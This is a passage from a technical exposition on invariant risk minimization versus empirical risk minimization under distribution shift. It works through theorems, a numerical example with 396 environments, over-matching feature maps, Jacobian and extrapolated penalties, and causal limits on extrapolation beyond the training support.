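Suppose instead that the new environment exactly reverses one training environment, μ_new = −μ_e, with the same noise. Cows now stand on sand as often as they stood on grass in that training environment, and camels stand on grass as often as they stood on sand. The ERM rule is wrong on nearly every example if the condition above holds. The environmental features of the new examples with label +1 lie around −μ_e, inside the ball that the construction placed there for training examples with label −1, so the feature map replaces them with zeros. The constructed predictor therefore gives the same answers as the optimal invariant predictor on all but a share p of the examples, where p is the bound on outlying training points.

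The distance condition excludes this case, since μ_new is at distance zero from −μ_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues write in an informal summary of the theorem that the constructed predictor has "almost 0 accuracy" when the correlations are reversed, but this claim is too broad. The construction also needs the balls around −μ_e, because without them half the training data would fall outside the remaining balls and the penalty would no longer be small.

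Some common tests of invariance use reversals of this kind. In Colored MNIST, images of handwritten digits are red or green, and the colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of images in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. Both colours occur in training, so a predictor that ignored red and green but relied on any colour it had not seen would pass this test.

This protection is limited. Let μ_e have squared length 1,000, with 1,000 features and ε = 1.5. If the new mean is −2μ_e, the squared distance of the new points from −μ_e averages 2,000, which puts them outside the ball, where the predictor uses the ERM rule. The points also fall outside, with an average of 1,810, if the mean is exactly reversed and then shifted by a vector w at right angles to all the training means, even though w is only 0.9 noise standard deviations per feature. If a change of lighting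 shifts the features in this way, the predictor that handled cows on sand correctly now mistakes nearly all of them for camels.

### The argument that IRM does not improve on ERM

Rosenfeld and colleagues divide new environments by their distance from the training data. If a new environment is similar to the training environments, "ERM already guarantees reasonable performance". If it is far away, the constructed predictor behaves like the ERM rule. If the training environments cover everything that can occur, IRM generalizes, but ERM or distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the highest risk among the training environments instead of the average, should do just as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues write in the conference abstract that in the nonlinear setting IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve" over ERM.

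An environment that exactly reverses the link between the environmental features and the label is a counterexample to the claim about nearby environments. The constructed predictor does well there because the environmental features still lie in the same region as the training data. ERM does well only if their link to the label is also similar to the one in training. In such environments, even a predictor built to show IRM's weakness does far better than ERM.

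Whether the claim about coverage holds depends on what the training environments must cover, which in the paper is the space of environments. If every environment that can occur is in the training set, DRO minimizes the worst-case risk by definition, so the claim is right about DRO. It is less certain for ERM, which minimizes an average. Suppose that a green background means a cow 90% of the time in nine training environments and 10% of the time in a tenth. The pooled figure is 82%, so ERM relies on the background and does badly in the tenth environment, even though that environment is in the training set.

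In the slides for their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues write instead that the environments would have to "cover" the space of features, and that ERM would then generalize just as well, but this does not follow. In the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the Gaussian inputs cover the whole plane in both training environments, yet ERM relies almost entirely on the unstable input X₂. DRO relies on it slightly more, with a weight of 20/21, because every predictor's risk is at least as high in the noisier environment, so DRO minimizes the risk in that environment alone. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, the solution of such a robust problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and no weighted average of the risks in these two environments yields a predictor with a weight near zero on X₂. IRM restricted to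 linear predictors drops X₂ on the same data.

Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem on the exact IRM constraint helps to distinguish coverage of features from coverage of environments. It allows any environment in which the label has a fixed conditional distribution given the invariant features. This class is far too large for a finite training set to cover, yet the theorem still gives the best worst-case risk. But it assumes that invariance in training carries over to all environments, which requires training data in every region of the environmental features, since the smoothed version of the constructed map violates this condition wherever the data leave a gap. So IRM with unrestricted feature maps needs coverage of the features, while DRO needs coverage of the environments. Two colours are easy to cover, but a thousand Gaussian features are not, as the figure of 10¹⁵ environments shows.

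For distant environments, the argument relies on the constructed predictor. The theorem proves that this predictor exists, but not that it minimizes the IRM objective or that training would find it. The objective barely depends on what a predictor does outside the balls, so the rule a trained network follows there depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds. The theorem thus rules out any general guarantee that a near-solution of the penalized IRM problem, with unrestricted feature maps, is invariant far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues are more careful in the slides, where they say there is "no reason to believe" that solving these objectives recovers more useful features than ERM does. IRM could still do better in practice.

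Another question in the slides is whether limiting the complexity of the feature map would help. For linear maps it does, once there are more environments than environmental features. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for some polynomial models in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. In their regression setting, the label is a polynomial function of hidden causes plus noise, and the input is a linear mixture of these causes with other variables that the label influences or that share a hidden cause with it. ERM stays biased towards these unstable variables even with infinite data. IRM with a tolerance τ on its penalty finds weights within about √τ of the ideal ones, using a number of examples that grows as 1/τ². The proof assumes that the search includes the ideal predictor and excludes predictors close to zero, which would satisfy the constraint trivially.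 They also find that when the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the label does not, both methods reach the same solution with similar amounts of data.

Restricting the candidates to low-degree polynomials excludes the constructed predictor, because such a polynomial cannot switch rules at the surface of a ball. But this safeguard requires on the order of nᵖ environments, where n is the number of inputs and p here is the degree of the polynomial. For 1,000 inputs and degree 2, that is about a million environments.

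## A worked example with 396 training environments

This example applies the theorem to a small case with the same single invariant feature z_c as before, μ_c = σ_c = 1 and equally common labels. The optimal invariant predictor then has a weight of 2, an accuracy of 84.1% and an average logistic loss of 0.356. There are also 100 environmental features, each with variance 1 in every environment.

Let u, v_1, …, v_99 be 100 unit vectors at right angles to one another. The training means are

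a·u + 50v_i and a·u − 50v_i, with a = 3 or 4 and i = 1, …, 99,

which makes 2 × 2 × 99 = 396 environments. The direction u stands for a tendency that all the environments share, such as cows standing on grass, and it is a little stronger in some than in others. Each v_i matters in only four environments. There it separates the two labels by 100 standard deviations, but it points one way in two of the four and the opposite way in the other two.

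### Linear feature maps

With 396 environments and 100 environmental features, the example is well past the threshold above which a linear feature map that satisfies the exact IRM constraint has to ignore z_e. The published theorem does not strictly apply, because one of its conditions fails when all the variances are equal. The conclusion still follows from an equation in its proof. For linear features Az_c + Bz_e with all variances equal to 1, a classifier w is optimal in environment e only if

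(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)w = 2Aμ_c + 2Bμ_e.

Only the last term depends on the environment, so subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another gives B(μ_e − μ_e′) = 0 for every pair of training environments. The means differ by u when two environments differ only in a, and by 100v_i when they differ only in the sign of v_i. These differences span all 100 dimensions, so B = 0. Both values of a are necessary, because if a were 3.5 everywhere, the best weight on the coordinate along u would be 7 in every environment, and a linear map could use that coordinate without violating invariance.

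If the input is a linear function of the features, one can find the invariant feature without IRM. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, average the inputs with label +1 in each environment and look for directions in which these averages do not vary. They prove that this recovers the invariant features when there are more environments than environmental features, with no condition on the variances. In the example, the averages have variance 0 along z_c, 0.25 along u and 25.3 along each v_i, so the method finds z_c. Their other method, which needs only two environments, compares variances and would fail here because the variances are all the same.

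All this concerns exact invariance. The penalized objective is far more lenient, as the ERM rule shows.

### The ERM rule

The ERM rule has the same weight of 2 on z_c, and symmetry determines most of its weights on z_e. Changing the sign of any v_i maps the set of training environments to itself, so the average loss doesn't change. The loss is strictly convex in the weights, so it has only one minimum, which must have the same symmetry. The weight on every v_i is therefore zero.

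That leaves a single weight c on the coordinate along u. The best value is 2a, which is 6 where a = 3 and 8 where a = 4. The average loss is still falling at c = 6 and already rising at c = 8, so its minimum lies between them. Numerical integration gives a minimum at about c = 6.1. This is close to 6 because the environments with a = 3 produce nearly all the errors and so dominate the average.

If an environment's mean has component m along u, the log-odds for an example with label +1 have mean 2 + cm and variance 4 + c². The accuracy of the ERM rule is then

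F((2 + cm)/√(4 + c²)).

This gives 99.92% for m = 3 and 99.998% for m = 4. Any c between 6 and 8 gives at least 99.9%, so the exact value of c hardly matters.

A linear feature map that outputs only z_c and the coordinate along u can implement this rule. It violates the exact constraint, since the best weight on u differs between environments. But its average loss is about 0.001, and its IRM penalty is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ because the predictor is confident and almost always right, so it has almost no errors to contribute to the gradient. The penalized objective is therefore lower for this linear predictor than for the optimal invariant one for any λ up to about a billion. Having more environments than environmental features rules out linear predictors like this one only under the exact constraint. In practice, IRM could fail on this example without any nonlinear construction.

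### The balls and the penalty

With ε = 2, there are 792 balls of radius √(2 × 100) = 14.1. They form 198 clusters of four overlapping balls. Each cluster lies 50 from the origin along some v_i or −v_i, and the centres of its balls have coordinates −4, −3, 3 and 4 along u.

The bound on the share of training points outside the balls is

p = e^(−100/8) = e^(−12.5) = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 4 in a million. The exact probability that a point leaves its own ball is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so it takes about 85 million examples to expect a single such point.

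For the penalty, the constants in the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues give

p² (100 × 3e² + 2‖μ_e‖²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ × 7,250 ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The direct calculation, which includes the invariant feature and the constant, replaces 7,250 with about 4,250 and gives a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁸. Using the exact probability instead of p lowers the bound to about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

The constructed predictor's advantage over the optimal invariant predictor is just as small. The ERM rule lowers the loss by about 0.3 on outlying points, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹ averaged over all points. This gain exceeds the penalty for every λ up to at least 6,000. However, the linear predictor that uses u gains 0.355, about 100 million times as much, so the constructed predictor does not minimize the penalized objective here. It is relevant to the exact constraint, which it satisfies if the data never leave the balls. No linear map that uses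 z_e can satisfy that constraint.

### Accuracy in four cases

The table gives the share of correct answers for the three predictors in the training environments and in three new ones. The noise is the same in every environment.

| Environment | Optimal invariant predictor | ERM rule | Constructed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 84.1% | at least 99.9% | 84.1% |
| New mean −3.5u (average training mean, reversed) | 84.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
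| New mean +3.5u (average training mean) | 84.1% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| New mean −3u − 50v_1 (exact reversal of one training environment) | 84.1% | 0.6% | 84.1% |

The ERM column comes from the formula above with m = −3.5, 3.5 and −3. If we reversed a training environment with a = 4 instead, the last figure in that column would fall to about 0.02%.

The new points at −3.5u and +3.5u fall outside the balls, so the constructed predictor agrees with the ERM rule on both. At +3.5u it does better than the optimal invariant predictor, but at −3.5u it is wrong on almost every example.

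In the last row, as in any exact reversal, the new points land inside existing balls, and the constructed predictor keeps its 84.1%. This is an exception to the summary in Rosenfeld and colleagues' slides that the predictor behaves like ERM on any test distribution "slightly different" from the training distributions. Another exception is a small shift, such as moving a training mean by one standard deviation, where the points stay in the ball and the predictor still ignores z_e.

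The ERM rule performs almost the same in the two reversed environments, because they differ mainly along v_1, where its weight is zero. The constructed predictor's accuracy, however, depends heavily on v_1. If the new mean is −3u − h·v_1 and h grows from 0 to 50, the average squared distance from the new points to the nearest centre is (50 − h)² + 100, which falls to the squared radius of 200 at h = 40. Accuracy is about 0.6% at h = 35 and 84% at h = 45. A test that varied only the link between u and the label, and kept one of the v_i at its training value, would not reveal the failure.

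The failure at −3.5u also doesn't require unusual values of any single feature. The coordinate along u is near 3.5 or −3.5, as in training, and each v_i coordinate is a standard normal draw, as in all but four of the training environments. Only the combination is new, because every training environment has some v_i coordinate near 50 or −50. The new environment lies between the clusters of training data, so checking that each feature stays within its training range would not detect the shift.

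### Checking the theorem's conditions

The theorem covers the environment with mean −3.5u, and both of its conditions hold. The nearest centres are those at −a·u ± 50v_i, at a distance of √(2500 + 0.25) = 50.0. The distance condition asks for at least 14.1 + 10δ, so δ can be as large as 3.586. The bound on the share of new points that land in a ball is then

q = 792 · e^(−12.86)/(√π × 3.586) ≈ 0.0003.

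The other condition requires the reversed environmental features to outweigh the invariant one. The new mean is the negative of the average of the training means, so every coefficient α_e is 1/396, and the weighted sum of squared lengths is 2500 + (9 + 16)/2 = 2512.5.

The ERM weights come least close to the best possible average log-odds when a = 3, where they achieve 3c = 18.2 out of 2 × 2509 = 5018. Hence 1 − γ is only 0.0036, because nearly all the information in any one environment lies along a v_i that the ERM rule ignores. The condition still holds, since

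0.0036 × 2512.5 ≈ 9.1, which is more than 1 + √(4 + c²) ≈ 7.4.

The same is true for any c between 6 and 8. The theorem then guarantees an error rate above 0.975 − 0.0003, or about 97.5%, and the actual error rate is 99.9%.

### A smaller gap

The example uses a distance of 50 standard deviations to satisfy the published condition. That condition requires a gap of about 45 to bring q down to 1%. With a gap of 20, the formula gives a q of several hundred, which is too large to tell us anything about a probability.

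The direct bound from the normal distribution shows that 20 is plenty. The surface of the nearest ball is then 5.9 standard deviations from the new mean, and

792 × F(−5.9) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶,

so at most about two new points in a million land in a ball. Counting the noise in all the other directions as well puts the share below 10⁻¹³ for a gap of 20, and below 5% for a gap of 15, which is barely more than the radius of a ball.

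Shrinking the gap to 20 does not change the ERM rule, because the rule puts no weight on the v_i. The differences between the means still span all 100 dimensions, so the argument about linear maps still holds. Every figure in the table stays the same to the precision shown.

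## Two further constructions that pass invariance tests

A small shift does not affect the constructed predictor, which fails only when new data fall outside the balls. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2022) describes a one-dimensional feature map that matches its training environments exactly but makes errors under even the smallest shift.

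### Three tests of invariance

Write z for the output of the feature map. Shui and colleagues consider three conditions that a method can impose on the training environments:

- z has the same distribution in every environment;
- among examples with a given label, z has the same distribution in every environment;
- among examples with a given value of z, the label has the same distribution in every environment.

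IRM targets the third condition. The first condition, that z has the same distribution in every environment, can do harm when the proportion of positive labels differs between environments. Suppose 10% of examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another, and a predictor based on z makes no errors in the first environment. If z has the same distribution in both, the predictor also labels 10% of examples positive in the second environment, so it is wrong on at least 80% of the examples there.

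The second condition implies the other two if every environment has the same mix of labels, because z and the label then have the same joint distribution everywhere. Shui and colleagues therefore build their theory on the second condition and suggest resampling the data to balance the labels.

### The folding map

In their example the input is a single number x. The first environment lies on [0, 2], with the positive examples below 1. The second lies on [3, 5], with the positive examples above 4, so the relation between x and the label is reversed. The feature map is

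φ(x) = x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2,

φ(x) = x − 2 for 3 ≤ x ≤ 4,

φ(x) = 5 − x for 4 < x ≤ 5,

and the classifier answers +1 if z is below 1 and −1 if it is above. Negative examples from the second environment, on [3, 4], land on [1, 2], where the negatives of the first already are. Positive examples on (4, 5] land on [0, 1). If x is uniform on each interval, z and the label have the same joint distribution in both environments. The predictor passes all three tests exactly and makes no training errors.

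Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had used a similar map for a problem in which the learner sees labels from one environment and only unlabeled inputs from the other. Their map shifts the intervals [−1, 0] and [1, 2] onto [0, 1] and puts the positives of one on top of the negatives of the other, so the error rates of any classifier on the mapped inputs add up to 1 across the two environments. Labels from both environments would have exposed this overlap. The learner in the folding example has those labels, and its errors appear in a third environment.

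Let the third environment be the second one moved to the left by τ, with τ below 0.5. The negatives now lie on [3 − τ, 4 − τ] and the positives on (4 − τ, 5 − τ]. For each label, the total variation distance from the second environment is τ, where total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula for φ does not cover the gap between 2 and 3, so suppose that the rule x − 2 continues into it. Two groups of points then go wrong:

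- negatives on [3 − τ, 3), which get a z below 1;
- positives on (4 − τ, 4], which get a z above 1.

Each group is a share τ/2 of the data, so the error rate is τ.

Only the first half of this error comes from the feature map. The rule "negative between 1 and 4" also fits the training data perfectly, and it classifies the points in the first half correctly. A continuous feature map can produce this rule if φ(x) equals x up to 2, stays at 2 until 3, and then equals 5 − x. This map matches the environments as exactly as the folding map does, and its error in the third environment is τ/2. Every predictor that fits the training data makes the remaining error, because points just below 4 are negative in the second environment and positive in the third.

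Shui and colleagues call the problem over-matching. Infinitely many feature maps match the training environments perfectly, and the objective does not favour simple maps over those that vary abruptly. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) gives a similar two-dimensional example, again with unlabeled data from the second environment. An unrestricted map reaches zero loss and a perfect match but gets every example in the second environment wrong, whereas a linear map matches the environments slightly less well but can get all those examples right.

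Over-matching differs from switching rules at the surface of a ball. The predictor that switches rules relies on an invariant feature near the training data, whereas the folding example has no such feature. The folding map discards nothing useful, but it converts each environment to a common scale by a separate rule, and those rules produce the match. The map's error grows in proportion to the shift, without a sudden jump.

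There is some evidence that trained networks match in this way. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that most methods fail on Colored MNIST because they reach invariance only on the training environments.

### A bound on the error in a new environment

Shui and colleagues propose to control over-matching by making the feature map smooth, and they motivate this with a bound. They measure performance by the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the classes, and allow the feature map to be random, so that an input x produces a distribution over z. Their bound is

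error in the new environment ≤ average training error + κ + α·τ.

Here κ is the largest total variation distance between the feature distributions of two training environments for the same label. For each label, τ bounds the distance between the new inputs and those of the nearest training environment. The coefficient α is the largest distance between the feature distributions of two inputs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

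To see why the bound holds, take the examples of one class. Their inputs in the new environment are within τ of those in some training environment. The feature map shrinks this distance to at most ατ, and since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average losses in the two environments differ by at most ατ. Replacing that training environment with the average over all of them adds at most κ to this difference.

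The bound is vacuous when its right side reaches 1. For any map with α = 1, this happens if the new examples of each class lie where that class does not occur in any training environment, because τ is then 1. The constructed predictor fails on examples of this kind.

A more serious problem is that α equals 1 for every non-constant deterministic map, because two different outputs are two distributions with no overlap. Ordinary neural networks are deterministic when in use. The bound gives τ for both the folding map, whose true error is exactly τ, and the continuous map, whose true error is τ/2.

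Shui and colleagues get round this by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the features. The distance between two such Gaussians with centres D apart is 2F(D/2σ) − 1, where F is again the standard normal distribution function. If the map can stretch distances between inputs by at most a factor L, and no two inputs are more than d apart, then

α ≤ 2F(Ld/2σ) − 1.

A small L therefore makes α small. (The published lemma uses a looser inequality, but it also divides by the number of features inside the exponent, which a direct calculation does not justify and which can make the stated value too low.)

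But a small α forces a higher training error. If all the feature distributions are within α of each other, then so are the distributions of any two classes, and no classifier can tell those two classes apart with a balanced error below (1 − α)/2. A predictor with training error η therefore has α of at least 1 − 2η. With η = 5% and τ = 0.3, the bound is 35% for the roughest map and at best 32% for the smoothest, if κ is zero. The smoothness term lowers the bound by at most 2ητ, so the case for smooth maps has to rest mainly on experiments.

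### The Jacobian penalty

The method adds a third term to the training objective, next to the loss and whichever invariance penalty is in use:

λ₁ · average of ‖∂φ(x̃)/∂x̃‖.

The Jacobian ∂φ/∂x̃ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs, and its norm here is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each point x̃ is a mixture, a weighted average of one training input from each environment, with positive weights drawn uniformly from those that sum to 1. Many mixtures fall between the environments, where the loss and the invariance penalty don't constrain the predictor.

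In the folding example, 36% of the mixtures fall in the gap between 2 and 3. The average slope over all mixtures is 0.64 for the continuous map and about 1.9 for a network that imitates the folding map with very steep sections in place of the jumps. The penalty therefore favours the right map, unlike the bound.

It also has the scaling loophole that Arjovsky and colleagues closed in the IRM penalty by holding the classifier fixed. Shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier's weights to match lowers the Jacobian penalty, and the objective doesn't prevent this.

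The mixtures also reach only part of the space beyond the training data, because they all lie within the convex hull of the training points. The folding map can therefore take any values below 0 or above 5. The gap is wider in high dimensions. In the example with 396 environments, if the input is the features themselves and the labels are drawn at random, a mixture of 396 points averages out most of their differences, and its environmental features lie about 3.6 from the origin. The constructed predictor's map passes all 100 environmental features through there, so its Jacobian has norm 10, against 1 for a map that returns only z_c. The penalty therefore detects this predictor. Points in the new environment at −3.5u, however, lie about 10.6 from the origin. A map that also drops z_e within a distance of 7 from the origin would pass the Jacobian test on nearly all mixtures but still be wrong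 on nearly every example in the new environment.

### Experiments with the Jacobian penalty

Shui and colleagues added the penalty to four methods. ERM has no invariance term. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains the feature map against a second network that predicts the environment from z, and is meant to enforce the first of the three conditions. CDANN also gives the second network the label, and is meant to enforce the second condition. IRM is meant to enforce the third.

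They used three image datasets. Colored MNIST has three environments, in which the colour does not match the label for 10%, 20% and 90% of the images. PACS shows seven kinds of object as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home shows 65 kinds in four styles. They tested on each environment in turn after training on the others, and chose hyperparameters on held-out data from the training environments. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the test environments, from five runs.

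| Method | Colored MNIST, without → with penalty | PACS, without → with penalty | Office-Home, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.9% → 54.5% | 77.7% → 79.7% | 54.7% → 55.9% |
| DANN | 51.1% → 55.7% | 79.2% → 81.6% | 56.1% → 58.3% |
| CDANN | 52.2% → 57.7% | 80.3% → 83.3% | 56.3% → 59.1% |
| IRM | 53.7% → 59.9% | 72.6% → 76.0% | 54.6% → 56.9% |

The penalty improved accuracy in all twelve cases, by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points. ERM improved too, although it does no matching, so part of the gain is the ordinary benefit of regularization. The three invariance methods gained more than ERM on every dataset, as expected if over-matching is part of the problem. On PACS, accuracy fell again when λ₁ was too large.

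In the hardest case, training used the two environments where colour is mostly reliable and testing used the reversed one. IRM rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while the other methods stayed at or below 31%. IRM still fell well short of the 75% that a predictor using only the digit's shape would get, since a quarter of the labels are randomly flipped.

Shui and colleagues also trained on the environments with 20% and 90% disagreement and varied the disagreement rate at test time, where the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Both networks were more than 95% accurate in the training environments. Colour and shape together allow at most 80% and 90% accuracy on fresh images from these environments, so the networks must have memorized some of the flipped labels, which is a quite different way to pass an invariance test.

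### A low training loss makes the penalty small

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, by Kotaro Yoshida and Konstantinos Slavakis, contains a short theorem about this. It concerns IRMv1, and π stands for the number that multiplies the output of Φ. The theorem assumes that the risk is never negative and that its derivative with respect to π changes at a rate of at most L, a constant that may depend on Φ. If the training risks add up to at most δ, then in every training environment

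|dR_e/dπ|² ≤ 2Lδ.

The proof changes π by g/L, where g is the derivative, in the direction that lowers the risk. Because the derivative changes no faster than L, this step lowers the risk by at least g²/(2L). The risk started at δ or less and cannot fall below zero, so g²/(2L) is at most δ.

Any feature map that achieves a low training loss therefore has a low IRMv1 penalty, whichever features it uses. If the landscape identifies the animal almost perfectly in every training environment, a predictor that relies on the landscape has almost no penalty. A large network that has memorized its training set also has a low penalty, regardless of how it performs on new data.

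The bound is often very loose. In the example with 396 environments, the linear predictor that uses u has a loss of about 0.002 where a = 3. For logistic loss, L is a quarter of the average squared output. L is about 113 here, so the bound is about 0.5, while the actual squared derivative is below 10⁻⁸.

The theorem's assumptions and proof do not involve similarity between training environments, although Yoshida and Slavakis present it as a result about environments that are too similar. They use similarity only in their discussion, to explain why an environmental feature might give a low loss everywhere. Similar environments also weaken the penalty directly, even when the loss is not low. In the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, the squared derivative at the ERM weights is 0.086 for variances of 10 and 20. Changing the variances to 14 and 16 leaves the ERM weights and the average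 loss the same but reduces the squared derivative to 0.0034. The invariant predictor has a lower objective than the ERM weights only if λ exceeds 82 in the first case and about 2,050 in the second.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives the same effect for a linear model. The environmental feature is μ_e times the label, plus noise, and a learned direction gives it weight a. The covariance between the label and that direction differs between two environments by a(μ_e − μ_e′) times the variance of the label. As the environments become alike, this difference vanishes for any a, so it no longer provides evidence that the direction is not invariant.

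### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy has two steps. The first, described earlier, squares each example's derivative before averaging, which gives a penalty J_e that is linear in the data distribution. The second borrows from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* the idea of extrapolating outside the convex hull of the training distributions. Because J_e is linear, a weighted sum of the J_e is the penalty for the corresponding mixture of environments, and the weights may be negative as long as they add up to 1.

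One version, mm-IRMv1, uses the worst such mixture with no weight below a chosen minimum m:

(1 − mE) · max J_e + m · Σ_e J_e,

where E is the number of training environments. With two environments, penalties of 0.1 and 0.3 and m = −1, the worst weights are −1 and 2 and the result is 0.5, as if there were a third environment harder than either. The other version, v-IRMv1, adds a multiple of the variance of the J_e to their sum.

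Neither version of the remedy adds new inputs. A mixture of the training environments with weights −1 and 2 still assigns no probability to inputs that have none in either environment, so the feature map remains unconstrained outside the training data. The constructed predictor still ties with the optimal invariant predictor if the data lie strictly inside the balls, and the folding map still ties with its continuous counterpart. The remedy targets environmental features that stay within their training range but whose relationship to the label changes.

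Even for that purpose, extrapolation contributes least when the environments are most alike. If all the J_e are equal, the first version reduces to J_e and the variance in the second is zero. Any gain then comes from squaring before averaging.

### Experiments with the extrapolated penalties

Yoshida and Slavakis first ran a larger version of the regression problem, with five invariant and five environmental inputs and a noise level e that differed between two training environments. They measured how far the learned weights were from the correct ones, which are 1 for each invariant input and 0 for each environmental input. The table gives the mean squared deviation for the invariant inputs, averaged over three runs.

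| Noise levels | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

IRMv1 gets worse as the environments become more similar, and the new penalties improve on it in each row. But in the first row, the spread between runs is larger than the average for all three methods. In the last row, even the best method does no better than a predictor that gives the invariant inputs no weight, which would score 1. mm-IRMv1 reduced the deviation on the environmental inputs by 36%, 56% and 18%.

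They then trained ResNet-18, an image network, on four datasets: Colored MNIST, a version of it with pictures of clothes, PACS, and VLCS. The first two had their colours reversed in the test environment. For PACS, the test images were art paintings. VLCS combines photographs from four collections.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored clothes | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
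| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

Over the four datasets, v-IRMv1 averages 69.3%, IRMv1 68.2% and mm-IRMv1 68.0%. ERM does best on PACS, where it also beats the two more recent IRM variants the paper tests, with or without extrapolation. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weaker results of mm-IRMv1 on images to its maximum, which can switch abruptly between environments during training. With a network of 0.3 million parameters instead of 11.7 million, mm-IRMv1 is the best of the three on Colored MNIST, at 67.0%.

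The most direct evidence that the theorem matters in practice comes from the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST training data. By then, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero, but it had lower test accuracy than the two new versions, whose penalties had fallen less.

The large gains over ERM on the two coloured datasets depend on tuning hyperparameters with data from the test environment, which a user would not have. Yoshida and Slavakis tuned only on training environments for PACS and VLCS, and the differences there between ERM and the IRM methods are mostly within the spread of the runs. Plain IRM on reversed colours scored 64.7% in their experiments and 40.7% in those of Shui and colleagues, who tuned on the training environments and used a penalty weight of 1 instead of a million.

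## Theorems on what training data can settle about unseen inputs

A better penalty may not prevent these failures, because the training data may lack information that any method would need. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the data are sufficient depends mostly on whether new inputs stay inside the region that the training data cover.

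### Interventions inside and outside the support

Their setting is regression with squared error. The label is

Y = g(X) + noise,

where g is the causal function. Hidden variables may influence both the inputs X and the noise, and in that case the best predictor on the training data differs from g. A new environment comes from an intervention, which replaces the process that generates X but leaves g and the noise as they were. The aim is the lowest worst-case error over a given set of interventions.

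The regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, fits this setting if we treat X₁ and X₂ as inputs, let g depend only on X₁, and describe the link between Y and X₂ as shared hidden noise. Setting X₂ to a million is then an intervention on the inputs.

An intervention is support-extending if it can produce inputs outside the training support, and support-reducing if it cannot. If a camera has taken pictures only by day, taking a larger share of them at noon is support-reducing, while taking pictures at night is support-extending.

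Interventions also differ in what they do to the hidden variables. Some remove confounding, which means that they make X independent of the hidden variables. The error of any predictor h is then

average of (g(X) − h(X))² + variance of the noise,

so g is the best choice. Christiansen and colleagues prove that g has the lowest worst-case error as soon as the set contains one intervention of this kind. Others preserve confounding, for example by adding a constant to X. A set of interventions is well-behaved if it contains one that removes confounding, or if all of its members preserve it.

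Without such a restriction, training data can be uninformative even in a simple linear problem. Let the hidden variable be H = σN, where N is noise of variance 1, and let it enter X and Y in training only as H/σ. The training distribution is then the same for every σ, so no amount of training data can determine σ. But if an intervention sets X equal to H, the best slope in the new environment depends on σ. It is β + 1/σ, where β is the slope of g, which gives β + 1 for σ = 1 and β + 10 for σ = 0.1.

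This example also illustrates the general definition, under which a training distribution admits generalization if one predictor comes arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case error in every model that could have produced that distribution. The definition does not depend on sample size.

If the training distribution determines g at every point of the support, it admits generalization to any well-behaved set of support-reducing interventions, however nonlinear g is. If one of the interventions removes confounding, the result holds because g is worst-case optimal and only its values on the support affect the error. If they all preserve confounding, it holds because the training distribution determines the distribution in every new environment.

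The assumption about g can fail. For example, with one Gaussian input X, a linear g and a hidden common cause of X and Y, many different slopes fit the training distribution equally well. An instrumental variable, which moves X and affects Y only through X, can supply the information needed to identify the slope. Data from several environments can do the same, as in the regression problem.

### Why unrestricted functions cannot extrapolate

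If g may be any continuous function, training data cannot guarantee a near-optimal worst-case error outside the support. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for interventions that reach some open region outside the support. For any predictor h and any number c, however large, there is a model with exactly the same training distribution in which the worst-case error of h exceeds the lowest possible by at least c. This holds even if the training data determine g perfectly on the support.

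The proof builds the bad model directly. Choose a region B, some distance away from the support, that one of the interventions reaches with probability r. Replace g by a function that equals g on the support and h + γ on B, and that runs continuously from one to the other in between. The training distribution does not change, but h is now off by γ on a share r of the new data. If the noise has variance v, it is enough to take

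γ = (√(2v + c) + √v) / √r.

With v = 1, r = 0.01 and c = 100, γ is about 111. The new causal function still has error v in this model, so a good predictor exists, but it cannot be identified from the training data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that fails on unseen inputs under a fixed data-generating process, whereas Christiansen's proof takes any given predictor and constructs a process under which it fails. Christiansen's result therefore applies to every method.

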